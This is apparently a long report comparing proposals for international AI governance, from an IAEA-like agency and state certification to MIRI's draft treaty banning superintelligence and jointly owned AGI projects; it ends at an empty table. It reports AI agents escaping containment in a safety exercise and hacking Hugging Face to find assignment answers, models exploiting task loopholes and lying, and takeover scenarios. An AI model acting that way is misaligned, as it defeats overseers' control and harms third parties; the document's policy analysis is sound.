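Leaders or ministers of 20 countries signed at the launch: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. So did the President of the European Commission. The list remained open, and Stanciuc counted 21 countries in the version the Dutch government published a day later.

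Others also supported the idea. Hallas (2026), in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, noted that it resembled a global body Anthropic had proposed. A candidate to succeed Guterres had just called for AI rules like those for nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

The absence of the United States and China limits what the signatories could achieve. According to the UN scientific panel, those two countries have about 90% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers. Even if every signatory opened all its data centres, inspectors would see at most a tenth of that computing power. The United Kingdom, which is also not a signatory, may still take up the idea. Stanciuc reports that its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during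 the country's coming presidency of the G20.

### Starting without the frontier states

Some supporters think an agency should begin anyway. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) call for a coalition of committed states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and companies to start an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist, both worked on the UN advisory body behind *Governing AI for Humanity*. They accept that the United States and China will be indispensable in the long run, but don't want them to "hold the entire process hostage at the outset".

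They argue that the main conflict is between governments and companies, more than between East and West. Every state, including the two frontier states, is trying to govern a technology that private firms develop with little public oversight. States without the expertise to regulate frontier models will import rules that others wrote, unless an agency helps them pool what they have. They criticise Altman's forum for leaving out the UN, where every country has a seat.

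The agency Chesterman and Hall propose would be much weaker than the IAEA. It would maintain a shared base of evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments strengthen their regulators, and give states a trusted place to exchange information about frontier risks. It would not license every model, and the proposal does not include a right to inspect companies without their consent. The agency would be closer to a permanent technical service for the UN process than to a nuclear inspectorate. It would be easier to set up than an inspectorate, but would do little to reassure a government that suspects a rival of cheating.

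Even the modest version has been slow to attract likely members. Besides the Gulf states, Chesterman and Hall name eight countries with the interest and capacity to build momentum: the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Switzerland, Singapore, India, Japan and South Korea. Of the eight, only Germany and Singapore were on the list when the Call for Control was launched in September.

The history of the IAEA gives them some support. Its Statute could take effect once 18 states had ratified it, provided they included at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The founders wanted several leading nuclear countries to join, but they didn't let either superpower block the agency by staying out. An AI agency with a similar rule would need a list of leading countries, and only two countries now clearly belong at the top of it.

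### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, try to solve two problems with the IAEA model. Frontier states don't want foreign inspectors in their companies' laboratories, and the IAEA depends on the Security Council for serious penalties. The proposal is for an International AI Organization that would certify states, a method known as jurisdictional certification. It would work as follows:

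1. Members agree on minimum safety standards for civilian AI.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law and gives a national regulator the power to enforce them.
3. The organisation audits the state. It checks that the laws exist and that the regulator is able to enforce them, and then grants or refuses a certificate.
4. Members ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified states. They can also stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to those states.

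As an example of a standard, Trager and colleagues suggest that regulators license models whose training takes more than about 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips. A licensed data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer, so a company that wanted to evade the rules would need a supplier willing to break them too. The training threshold was already low in 2023, when outsiders estimated that training GPT-4 had taken roughly 20 times as many operations. Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust the threshold over time.

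Civil aviation already works much this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well each state supervises its airlines, but it cannot ground a plane. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can restrict airlines from countries that fall short of ICAO standards. In May 2021, without a vote by any treaty body, it downgraded Mexico, whose airlines then could not add new routes to the United States. Mexico changed its aviation law and hired more inspectors, and the FAA restored its rating in September 2023.

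The Financial Action Task Force likewise assesses countries and publishes "black" and "grey" lists of those with weak controls on money laundering. Banks elsewhere tend to be more suspicious of customers from listed countries, which gives those governments a reason to get off the lists.

To stop members from leaving enforcement to one another, Trager and colleagues also propose that a state could keep its certificate only if its own law contained the trade bans. Punishing an offender normally requires several governments to find the political will at the same time. Under this rule, the bans would apply by default, and governments would need to act together to avoid them. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and others, which found that treaties with enforcement provisions tied to trade and finance were the most likely to achieve their aims.

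Certification would also protect secrets better than direct inspection would. Less advanced states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology, and frontier states would fear the same with AI. If the American regulator inspects American companies, no foreign official needs to see a model's parameters. But each frontier state would be checking its own most valuable companies. Foreign auditors would see the regulator's procedures and records, but might not learn about a dangerous model the regulator had chosen to overlook. The scheme also leaves out military AI, which Trager and colleagues think will take longer to regulate.

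A bigger difficulty is who would enforce the rules against whom. Mexico gave way because its airlines needed the American market. But the United States is the leading supplier of AI, and many foreign companies depend on its models, so a ban on products made with American AI would hurt the countries imposing it, perhaps more than it hurt the United States. Certification could therefore work well against a small country that offered itself as a haven for reckless developers, but it would be much less likely to bring in a frontier state that refused to join.

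Importing countries do have some leverage over chips. The Netherlands, which signed the Call for Control, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. But those machines contain American components, and the United States already uses that fact to influence where ASML can sell them.

The proposals differ most in whom the body would check and what would happen if it found a problem.

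| Proposal | Whom the body would check | Strongest tool | Who would start it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2023) | Developers above a threshold | Restrictions on deployment | Not specified |
| Altman (July 2026) | Frontier companies and participating countries | Loss of access to the technology | The United States |
| Call for Control (2026) | Not specified | Not specified | UN member states |
| Chesterman and Hall (2026) | Nobody by compulsion | Shared standards and information | A coalition of willing states and organisations |
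| Trager and colleagues (2023) | States | Trade and chip bans by other members | A group of aligned states |

### Can an agency control software?

The most common objection to all these plans is that the IAEA monitors a scarce material, while AI is software. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy calls an AI counterpart of the IAEA unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control.

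Nuclear material is much easier to track than an AI model. A country that wants a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes reactors or enrichment plants that are expensive and hard to hide. Inspectors can detect missing material by comparing the stock with the records. A trained AI model is a file, so a thief can copy it and leave the original in place. Once a company publishes a model's weights, no agency can recall them. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it.

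Supporters reply that the agency should track chips. AI development needs algorithms, data and compute, and Trager and colleagues think compute may be the easiest of these to control because it is "rivalrous", meaning that a chip held by one party can't be held by another. Chips can also be counted, and only a few companies can make the best ones. An agency could keep a register of who owns them and where they are, much as the IAEA tracks nuclear material. OpenAI's founders also wrote in 2023 that tracking compute and energy use could make an agency workable. It is a separate technical question whether inspectors could tell what the chips were being used for.

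Bayer (2026), in *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, suggests creating an artificial bottleneck. Many users reach frontier models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. Bayer's EU-led organisation would control access to the models by licensing these connections, possibly under a dedicated internet domain. This could help against misuse by customers, but it would not cover open-weight models that people run on their own machines or models that a company uses only internally, where the first signs of a loss of control might appear.

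The chip argument works well for training new frontier models, which still takes enormous data centres. It is weaker for models that already exist, and it weakens with time. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics, so the IAEA has used the same figure of eight kilograms for decades. AI has no such constant, because better algorithms keep reducing the number of operations needed to reach a given level of performance. An agency would have to keep lowering its threshold to catch equally capable models, and would have more developers and data centres to inspect each time.

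## Third view: a treaty that bans superintelligence

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence think nobody can yet tell a safe AI project from a dangerous one, and want states to prohibit its development until somebody can. Supporters of an inspection agency, by contrast, assume that regulators could make this distinction. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition that would last until the public strongly supported building superintelligence and scientists broadly agreed that developers could do so safely and keep it under control.

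The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group in Berkeley. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft treaty of 15 articles. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI published the paper in its 2026 conference proceedings, without the appendix that contains the treaty text.

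### The argument for prohibition

The case for a ban starts from the fact that developers train AI models rather than writing their behaviour line by line. Training adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, and nobody can read from those numbers what the model will do in a new situation, or edit them to give it a chosen goal. Scher and colleagues point out that developers have not solved much easier problems. Users can still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models still exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users.

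A more recent incident supports them. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. This is good evidence that today's controls fail, but it leaves open whether better ones could be ready before superintelligence is.

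OpenAI's former Superalignment team hoped to automate safety research by having AI systems work out how to control their more capable successors, and a team at Anthropic is pursuing the same goal. Scher and colleagues accept that this might work if companies became far more cautious. But early systems may not be good enough at the research, and those that are may already be untrustworthy.

The next premise is that one failure could be final. Engineers can find and fix a fault after a plane crash, but a superintelligence that escaped control might kill or disempower everyone who could fix it, either to stop them interfering or as a side effect of pursuing another goal. Advocates of defensive technology, such as Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, put more faith in strengthening society's defences as AI advances. Scher and colleagues reply that attack may stay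 cheaper than defence in some fields, such as biological weapons, and that defenders may be too slow in others.

In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% risk would be far more than governments tolerate from nuclear power or any other technology.

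If both premises hold, a licensing agency would not help. A regulator that issues licences needs a way to tell safe projects from unsafe ones. But nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and regulators know no more than companies about how to align one with human values. A licensed developer could follow every rule and still cause the catastrophe.

Supporters of licensing, including OpenAI's founders in their 2023 proposal, would reject this step. They can reply that an agency could refuse every application until the science improves, which would in effect be a ban. The two sides would then disagree about whether officials without a reliable test would keep refusing when companies and governments pressed them to approve.

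Finally, the ban has to be global. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another country would probably reach the frontier within a couple of years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, would prefer that the United States race ahead, slow its rivals down, and use the time its lead provides for safety work. MIRI's researchers think that no country could make superintelligence safe in that time.

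### What the treaty would forbid

Members would promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that ability, so the practical limits are on the number of operations used to train an AI.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Advance report, inspectors' approval and monitoring |
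| More than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. The treaty would cap training at 10²⁴ operations, the point at which Trager and colleagues suggested developers would need a licence. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from 2024, took about three times as many. MIRI's *Summary* says about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ by 2025, starting with GPT-4. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones above the ceiling. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods keep making models of a given size more capable.

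In the monitored range, a developer would have to show its code and data to the treaty's technical body and use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the training run in writing. The technical body could stop a run that produced worrying abilities. It could also make exceptions, even above the ceiling, for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

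The rules on chips support the training limits. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would spare hobbyists but affect some university laboratories. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach it in less than three hours.

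Owners could keep their chips and run permitted models on them. Inspectors would check that nobody was using the chips for prohibited training, if they can find reliable ways to tell. States would have 120 days to locate the clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. But the draft's appendix allows two years to find clusters of 16 to 100 chips, so the 120-day deadline looks unrealistic for the smallest ones. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, and members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members.

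### Restrictions on research

Limits on compute alone would leave developers free to get more out of each operation. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into:

- training methods that would greatly increase general capabilities or reduce the compute they require;
- ways of training a model across many sites, outside monitored facilities;
- more efficient AI chips and better ways of making them.

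The technical body would class some of this research as controlled, meaning governments would monitor it, and the rest as prohibited. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Each state would need an agency to enforce the rules, and American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and track their employment. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development.

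Scher and colleagues cite American nuclear law as a precedent for restricting AI research. Since 1946, that law has treated information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even outside government. Courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before it reached the Supreme Court. A ban on publishing AI research would affect many more people, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

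### Who would run it?

A second version of the treaty, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. The draft would set up an International Superintelligence Agency with three organs, like the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. All members would meet in a conference, an executive council would approve inspections, and a technical secretariat would do the daily work. Scher and colleagues leave out the conference and give control to the United States and China.

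| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|
| Organs | Executive Council, Coalition Technical Body | Conference of the Parties, Executive Council, Technical Secretariat |
| Council members | The United States and China at first | The UN Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected states |
| Council decisions | Consensus | Usually a majority |
| Amendments | The council adopts them | They fail if any member state objects |
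| Restricted research | Work that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification | Almost any improvement to frontier methods, and all research into AI other than machine learning |

Both have the same training limits and 16-chip rule, and both would let the director-general tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days without the council's approval.

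A council of two would reflect who has the chips, and could act quickly when its members agreed. But either member could veto a surprise inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues rely on American and Chinese intelligence services to make up for this. Amendments would also bind states that had no vote on them, and a French laboratory would need permission from both Washington and Beijing to train even a medium-sized model. The treaty would prevent a monopoly on superintelligence by banning it, but it would give two governments control over which new general-purpose models anyone else could train.

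### Withdrawal, sanctions and force

The treaty would have no end date. A state could leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. The Chemical Weapons Convention has similar wording but requires only 90 days' notice. Before leaving, the state would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A government leaving to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, noting that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

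Article XII, "Protective Actions", would let a member take necessary and proportionate action to stop anyone, inside or outside the treaty, from building superintelligence if it had credible evidence that they were trying to. Except in emergencies, the member would first have to try measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, it could use cyberattacks, seize chips or destroy AI hardware by military force.

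States could threaten such an attack without a treaty, but the article would attach conditions. The attacker would have to limit harm to civilians, publish its reasons and targets, and stop once the threat was gone. It could not annex territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate, but a state outside the treaty would not have made that promise. The council would review the attack but would not have to approve it first.

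This power is broader than it looks, because the draft presumes that any unauthorised training run above the limits is an attempt to create superintelligence. A run smaller than DeepSeek-V3's could therefore be grounds for an attack, if the attacker could show that force was necessary and proportionate. Scher and colleagues made the threat explicit because they think clear terms will deter more states.

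### What the drafters concede

Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses and say that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist. They also say it would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, hurting industry and financial markets, and possibly exposing secrets to inspectors. Governments could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor computing, although Scher and colleagues think a race to superintelligence would concentrate power more dangerously.

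They expect the agreement to work if states adopt it soon, but warn that new methods of developing AI could make it ineffective. They do not expect governments to adopt it all at once, and sketch a path in which the United States and China first promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits.

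### ControlAI's campaign and the American bill

ControlAI, a non-profit campaign group, is trying to build the political support that such a treaty lacks. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then negotiate a treaty. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) proposes export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against states that try to build it, and does not mention military force. More than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have joined a call for binding limits, which could include a ban. American supporters of a ban include Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

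Miotti compares the plan to nuclear non-proliferation and notes that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the nuclear powers kept their weapons and built many more, whereas this treaty would require the two leading AI powers to give up the superintelligence they are racing to build.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligence permanently. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had safety rules in place, and make it US policy to seek international agreements. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

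The bill's definition, according to the sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. By most definitions that is AGI, so the bill would ban systems well short of MIRI's threshold, which is the ability to destroy humanity.

The bill has not passed. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it. If MIRI's six-month estimate is right, an American ban would achieve little unless other countries soon adopted similar bans.

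### Would better algorithms defeat the ban?

Better algorithms would weaken the treaty's ceiling, just as they would weaken an inspection agency's threshold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. GPT-4 took roughly 20 times as many operations as the treaty's ceiling allows, but at that rate developers could train an equally capable model under the ceiling within three years. A model that needs 1,000 times the permitted number of operations today would fit under the ceiling in a little over six years.

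The restrictions on research are meant to prevent this. If they slowed the improvement from threefold to 1.3-fold a year, say, the same 1,000-fold margin would last about 26 years. The technical body could also lower the ceiling, but if it kept doing so, it would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much compute as two years of average progress. A small team might make a discovery like that on ordinary hardware without inspectors noticing.

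AI systems could also do the research themselves. The treaty limits training but mostly leaves people free to run existing models. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that the models available then did not obviously seem capable of contributing much to creating superintelligence, but models have improved a great deal since. If today's systems can find better algorithms, the agreement would need much more intrusive checks, because inspectors would have to monitor what models are doing as well as which ones developers are training.

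The objection is therefore strong against a fixed compute limit but weaker against a ban that also slows research. Such a ban could delay superintelligence, perhaps by decades if the research rules worked, but it is unlikely to hold indefinitely.

### What would a ban give up?

Countries gave up chemical weapons partly because their armies had found little use for them. Superintelligence that worked as intended could be far more valuable, perhaps curing diseases and making people much richer. Under MIRI's treaty, the world might wait decades for those benefits.

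Scher and colleagues reply that people would keep today's models and could still develop AI for particular purposes, such as discovering drugs. This would preserve some of AI's benefits, but not those that require a more capable general system. Whether the ban is justified therefore depends mainly on how likely a catastrophe is.

How long a delay a ban would justify depends on the risk of extinction and on how many deaths superintelligence would prevent, and it can be roughly calculated. About 62 million people die each year. Suppose superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived. A 10% chance of extinction means about 820 million expected deaths among people alive today, so removing that risk would justify a delay of about 13 years. If superintelligence would prevent only one death in ten, the justified delay rises to about 130 years. If, in addition, the risk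 of extinction is only 1%, the delay falls back to about 13 years. Counting the future generations that extinction would prevent would strengthen the case for waiting, while a ban that removed only part of the risk would justify less delay.

Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the ban once researchers have a multi-year record of solving alignment problems, experts agree that the methods work, and governments have strong controls against misuse. Another condition they suggest is a globally monitored project to develop advanced AI with due caution.

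## Fourth view: one jointly owned AGI project

A ban on superintelligence leaves open who would build advanced AI once scientists knew how to do it safely. Supporters of a joint project want governments to settle that at the start by creating one international laboratory, owned by its member states, and reserving the most advanced work for it. The United States proposed something similar for nuclear energy in 1946. Supporters also draw on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and on Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global satellite network.

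### The case for building together

Developers race because each expects a competitor to carry on if it stops. A laboratory with no competitors could spend six months testing a model without falling behind anyone. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals on extinction risk, makes this argument for a single world AGI project. The project's researchers could study how to control very powerful systems because a global cap on compute would stop anyone else from overtaking them.

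Joint ownership is meant to deal with monopoly. A company that built AGI alone could keep most of the profits and decide who used the model. If states owned the model together, they would have to agree on both, and governments without a frontier developer would have a say for the first time.

A joint project stops racing only if every serious competitor joins it or gives up, so most proposals also prohibit rival projects. Joint ownership prevents a monopoly only if no single member can outvote the others or seize the technology. The three precedents handled these problems very differently.

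### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented his government's plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could help make a bomb, starting with the uranium mines. Countries could do safer work, such as research with small reactors, with a licence from the authority.

The plan drew on a report that Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had overseen for the US government, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its main scientific adviser. The report argued that inspection alone would fail, because inspectors would have to work out what each country's enrichment plants were for. If only the authority could run such plants, any national plant would be a breach, whatever its stated purpose. The report also proposed spreading the authority's plants around the world, so that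 a government that seized the ones on its territory would not gain a decisive lead.

Baruch added penalties for any country that made a bomb or seized one of the authority's plants, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its stock only once the control system was working.

The Soviet Union had several reasons to refuse. The United States would keep its bombs during the transition, while other countries opened their mines and factories to foreigners. Moscow expected the Americans and their allies to have a majority in the authority, which would then control part of the Soviet economy. Without the veto, the same majority could vote to punish the Soviet Union. Stalin had also ordered his own scientists to build a bomb.

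Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that put disarmament first. States would ban nuclear weapons at once and destroy existing stocks within three months. Each government would punish violators under its own law, and the veto would remain. In 1947 the Soviet Union added periodic international inspections to its proposal, but individual countries would still have owned the plants.

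Ten of the commission's twelve members backed the American plan in December 1946, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan failed without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Guerreschi's *Harnessing AI Risk* (2023), which proposes a similar plan for AI, blames the Soviet refusal for the arms race. That explanation is too simple, because the Soviet bomb programme was already under way and the American terms gave Stalin little reason to stop it.

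The dispute over the order of steps would probably return with AI. Before handing over its best models, the leading country would want proof that its rivals had stopped. The rivals would want the leader to stop first, because otherwise it could use the transition to get further ahead.

### A monopoly on advanced AI

The closest AI counterpart to the Baruch Plan is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would develop advanced AI at a single international facility, with a moratorium on such development everywhere else. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, suggest limiting outside training runs to 10²⁴ operations, the same ceiling as in MIRI's draft treaty. Cloud-computing companies would have to block larger runs, and members would withhold AI chips from countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

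MAGIC would start with models about as capable as existing ones and try to make provably safe versions. If it succeeded, it would slowly make them more capable, and otherwise it would stop and wait for better science. Its first products would be narrow systems for scientific problems, such as finding medical treatments, and it would share the results with all members.

The facility would be cut off from the internet and might be in a country such as Singapore that has good relations with both the United States and China. Scientists would work in separate compartments and could go to prison for revealing secrets. They could not take similar jobs elsewhere after leaving.

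These precautions limit how far members would jointly own the project in practice. Hausenloy and colleagues want as many states as possible to join the moratorium but would admit only selected researchers to the most advanced work. Even researchers from member states would see results only after vetting, because a method that made small, safe models more capable might do the same for large, dangerous ones. A typical member would therefore give up its own frontier development for a share of the benefits and a promise that the facility was being run responsibly. The proposal does not specify who would own the trained models or how members would divide the costs, and it sets aside whether governments would agree.

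Guerreschi's version is more explicit about ownership. Members would transfer their advanced AI assets, including intellectual property, to a Global AI Lab. Members and their companies would have equal rights to use what the lab produced. A separate organisation would enforce a ban on dangerous AI elsewhere.

Ownership would also be less secure than it was meant to be under the Baruch Plan, because an employee could give a government the whole model by copying its weights, the numbers that training produces.

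### CERN and the "island"

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954 because none of them could easily afford a large particle accelerator alone. It now has 25 member states, which contribute roughly in proportion to their national income. CERN does no military work and publishes its results, so countries that pay nothing can still learn from them.

CERN has no legal monopoly. For decades its main competitor was Fermilab, near Chicago, where physicists discovered the top quark in 1995. CERN now has the world's most powerful collider because the machine costs billions and other governments have chosen not to build one, though any country still could.

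Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who later chaired the UK's AI Safety Institute, used CERN as a precedent for a much stricter project. In *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, an April 2023 *Financial Times* essay, he imagined an "island", a highly secure facility where experts would try to build superintelligence. Trying to build it anywhere else would be illegal, and companies could sell the results only once the systems were provably safe. He called it a thought experiment and did not say who would own the models or pay for the work.

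Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has also supported a CERN for AI. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) reports that he called it the "best path" for the final few years before AGI. In 2025 Hassabis said that a body like the IAEA should accompany the joint project and watch for unsafe projects elsewhere. This would stop short of a general ban on other projects, and he has not set out how members would own or fund the laboratory.

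Wasil argues that a joint laboratory can reduce racing only if states ban similar research outside it and can check that the ban holds. He expects any such agreement to weaken eventually, as relations between governments change, so the researchers might have 10, 30 or 50 years to learn how to build superintelligence safely.

CERN is therefore a good precedent for pooling money and scientists, but a poor one for ending a race. Copying its openness would also be dangerous, because publishing methods for building AGI would help every competitor. Yet if the laboratory kept its methods secret, it would lose much of what has made CERN easy for governments to trust.

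### How Intelsat shared control

Intelsat, founded in 1964, was a business whose members invested in a satellite system, paid to use it and received a return on their investment. Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill argue for it as a precedent in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). They think Intelsat may be a better guide than a physics laboratory or a weapons programme because they expect AGI to be mainly a commercial technology.

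The United States could have built the system alone. It was well ahead in communications satellites, and AT&T, which handled nearly all American international telephone calls, wanted to launch its own network. But the government wanted to win influence in poorer countries before the Soviet Union did, and it expected AT&T to serve mainly rich ones. It also disliked the idea of a private monopoly. In 1962 Congress set up a new company, COMSAT, to build a global system with other countries.

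The first agreement took two years. The United States negotiated with a small group of allies and avoided the UN, where it feared Soviet delays and a rule of one vote per country. To get favourable terms quickly, it promised to renegotiate them later.

The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gave each member a quota based on its expected use. The quota determined the member's votes and its share of the costs and ownership of the satellites. The United States had 61%, the United Kingdom 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. The American share of the initial $200 million budget was $122 million.

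New members would dilute these shares, but together they could take no more than 17%. The American share could not fall below 83% of 61%, or about 50.6%, so the United States could always win an ordinary vote. Important decisions, such as the choice of satellite, needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percentage points. If members had not agreed after 60 days, some of these decisions needed only 8.5 points beyond the American votes. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so they and the United States could then overrule all of Western Europe.

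The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, reduced American control. The United Nations Treaty Series text, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), limited any one governor to 40% of the votes on the board, however much that governor's country used the system. Substantive decisions required either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors. The United States could block a proposal under the first rule but not the second. COMSAT also lost its role as permanent manager.

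Poorer countries still had little influence. At the 1969 talks, Kuwait complained that if countries invested in proportion to their use, fewer than ten of them would hold over two thirds of the shares (*Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements*, 1969).

By 1996 Intelsat had 139 members and the American share had fallen to 19%, according to *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The American share was still the largest. Competition had grown, partly because the United States decided in 1984 to let private companies launch rival systems. Governments privatised Intelsat in 2001.

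Intelsat had nearly all the international satellite market for over a decade, but it owed this more to its technical lead than to law. The main 1964 agreement aimed for a single global system but did not prohibit others. The 1973 agreement required members to consult Intelsat before setting up a separate international system, but Intelsat could only make recommendations, and military systems were exempt. The first agreement also let members use inventions from Intelsat's contracts free of charge for its satellites, but not those concerning rockets, which could also carry nuclear warheads.

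### Intelsat for AGI

In 2025, Hadshar and MacAskill left open who the members would be and how voting shares would be divided. MacAskill proposed specific terms in January 2026, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. He describes them as a best guess that is almost certainly wrong in its details.

The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The first five already share intelligence, and the others are important to the chip industry. Ownership would be divided as follows:

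| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries that keep the project's rules, whether or not they join | 10% |
| Other investors, including companies | 23% |

Votes would be allocated by ownership share, except that companies would have no votes. The United States could decide most matters alone, but major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to train into it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

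The project would own its models and pay one or more existing companies to develop them. Members could train other models with more than 10²⁷ operations only with the project's approval and under oversight to ensure that those models could not do much AI research. This limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. A data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would reach MAGIC's limit in a few hours but take nearly four months to reach this one.

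Because the United States would hold most of the votes and half the computing power, MacAskill adds physical safeguards. The other half of the data centres would be in other founding countries, and each founder's leaders could shut down every data centre. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt each model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that at least six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had a similar aim when it proposed spreading nuclear plants around the world. This is harder with AI, because a model normally has to be decrypted on the chips that run it, and the government hosting those chips might find a way to copy it.

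Intelsat's most attractive feature for other countries was that American control declined over time. Forethought's 2025 paper explains that all sides expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States was willing to give up later influence in return for control of the early decisions. With AGI, the lead might grow instead. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, the permanent terms can wait until five years after AGI arrives or 2045, whichever comes first. By then the United States might need its partners much less, and they would have little to bargain with beyond the kill switches and the divided weights.

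### Ownership, bans and money

| Proposal | Development outside the project | Owner of the model weights | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
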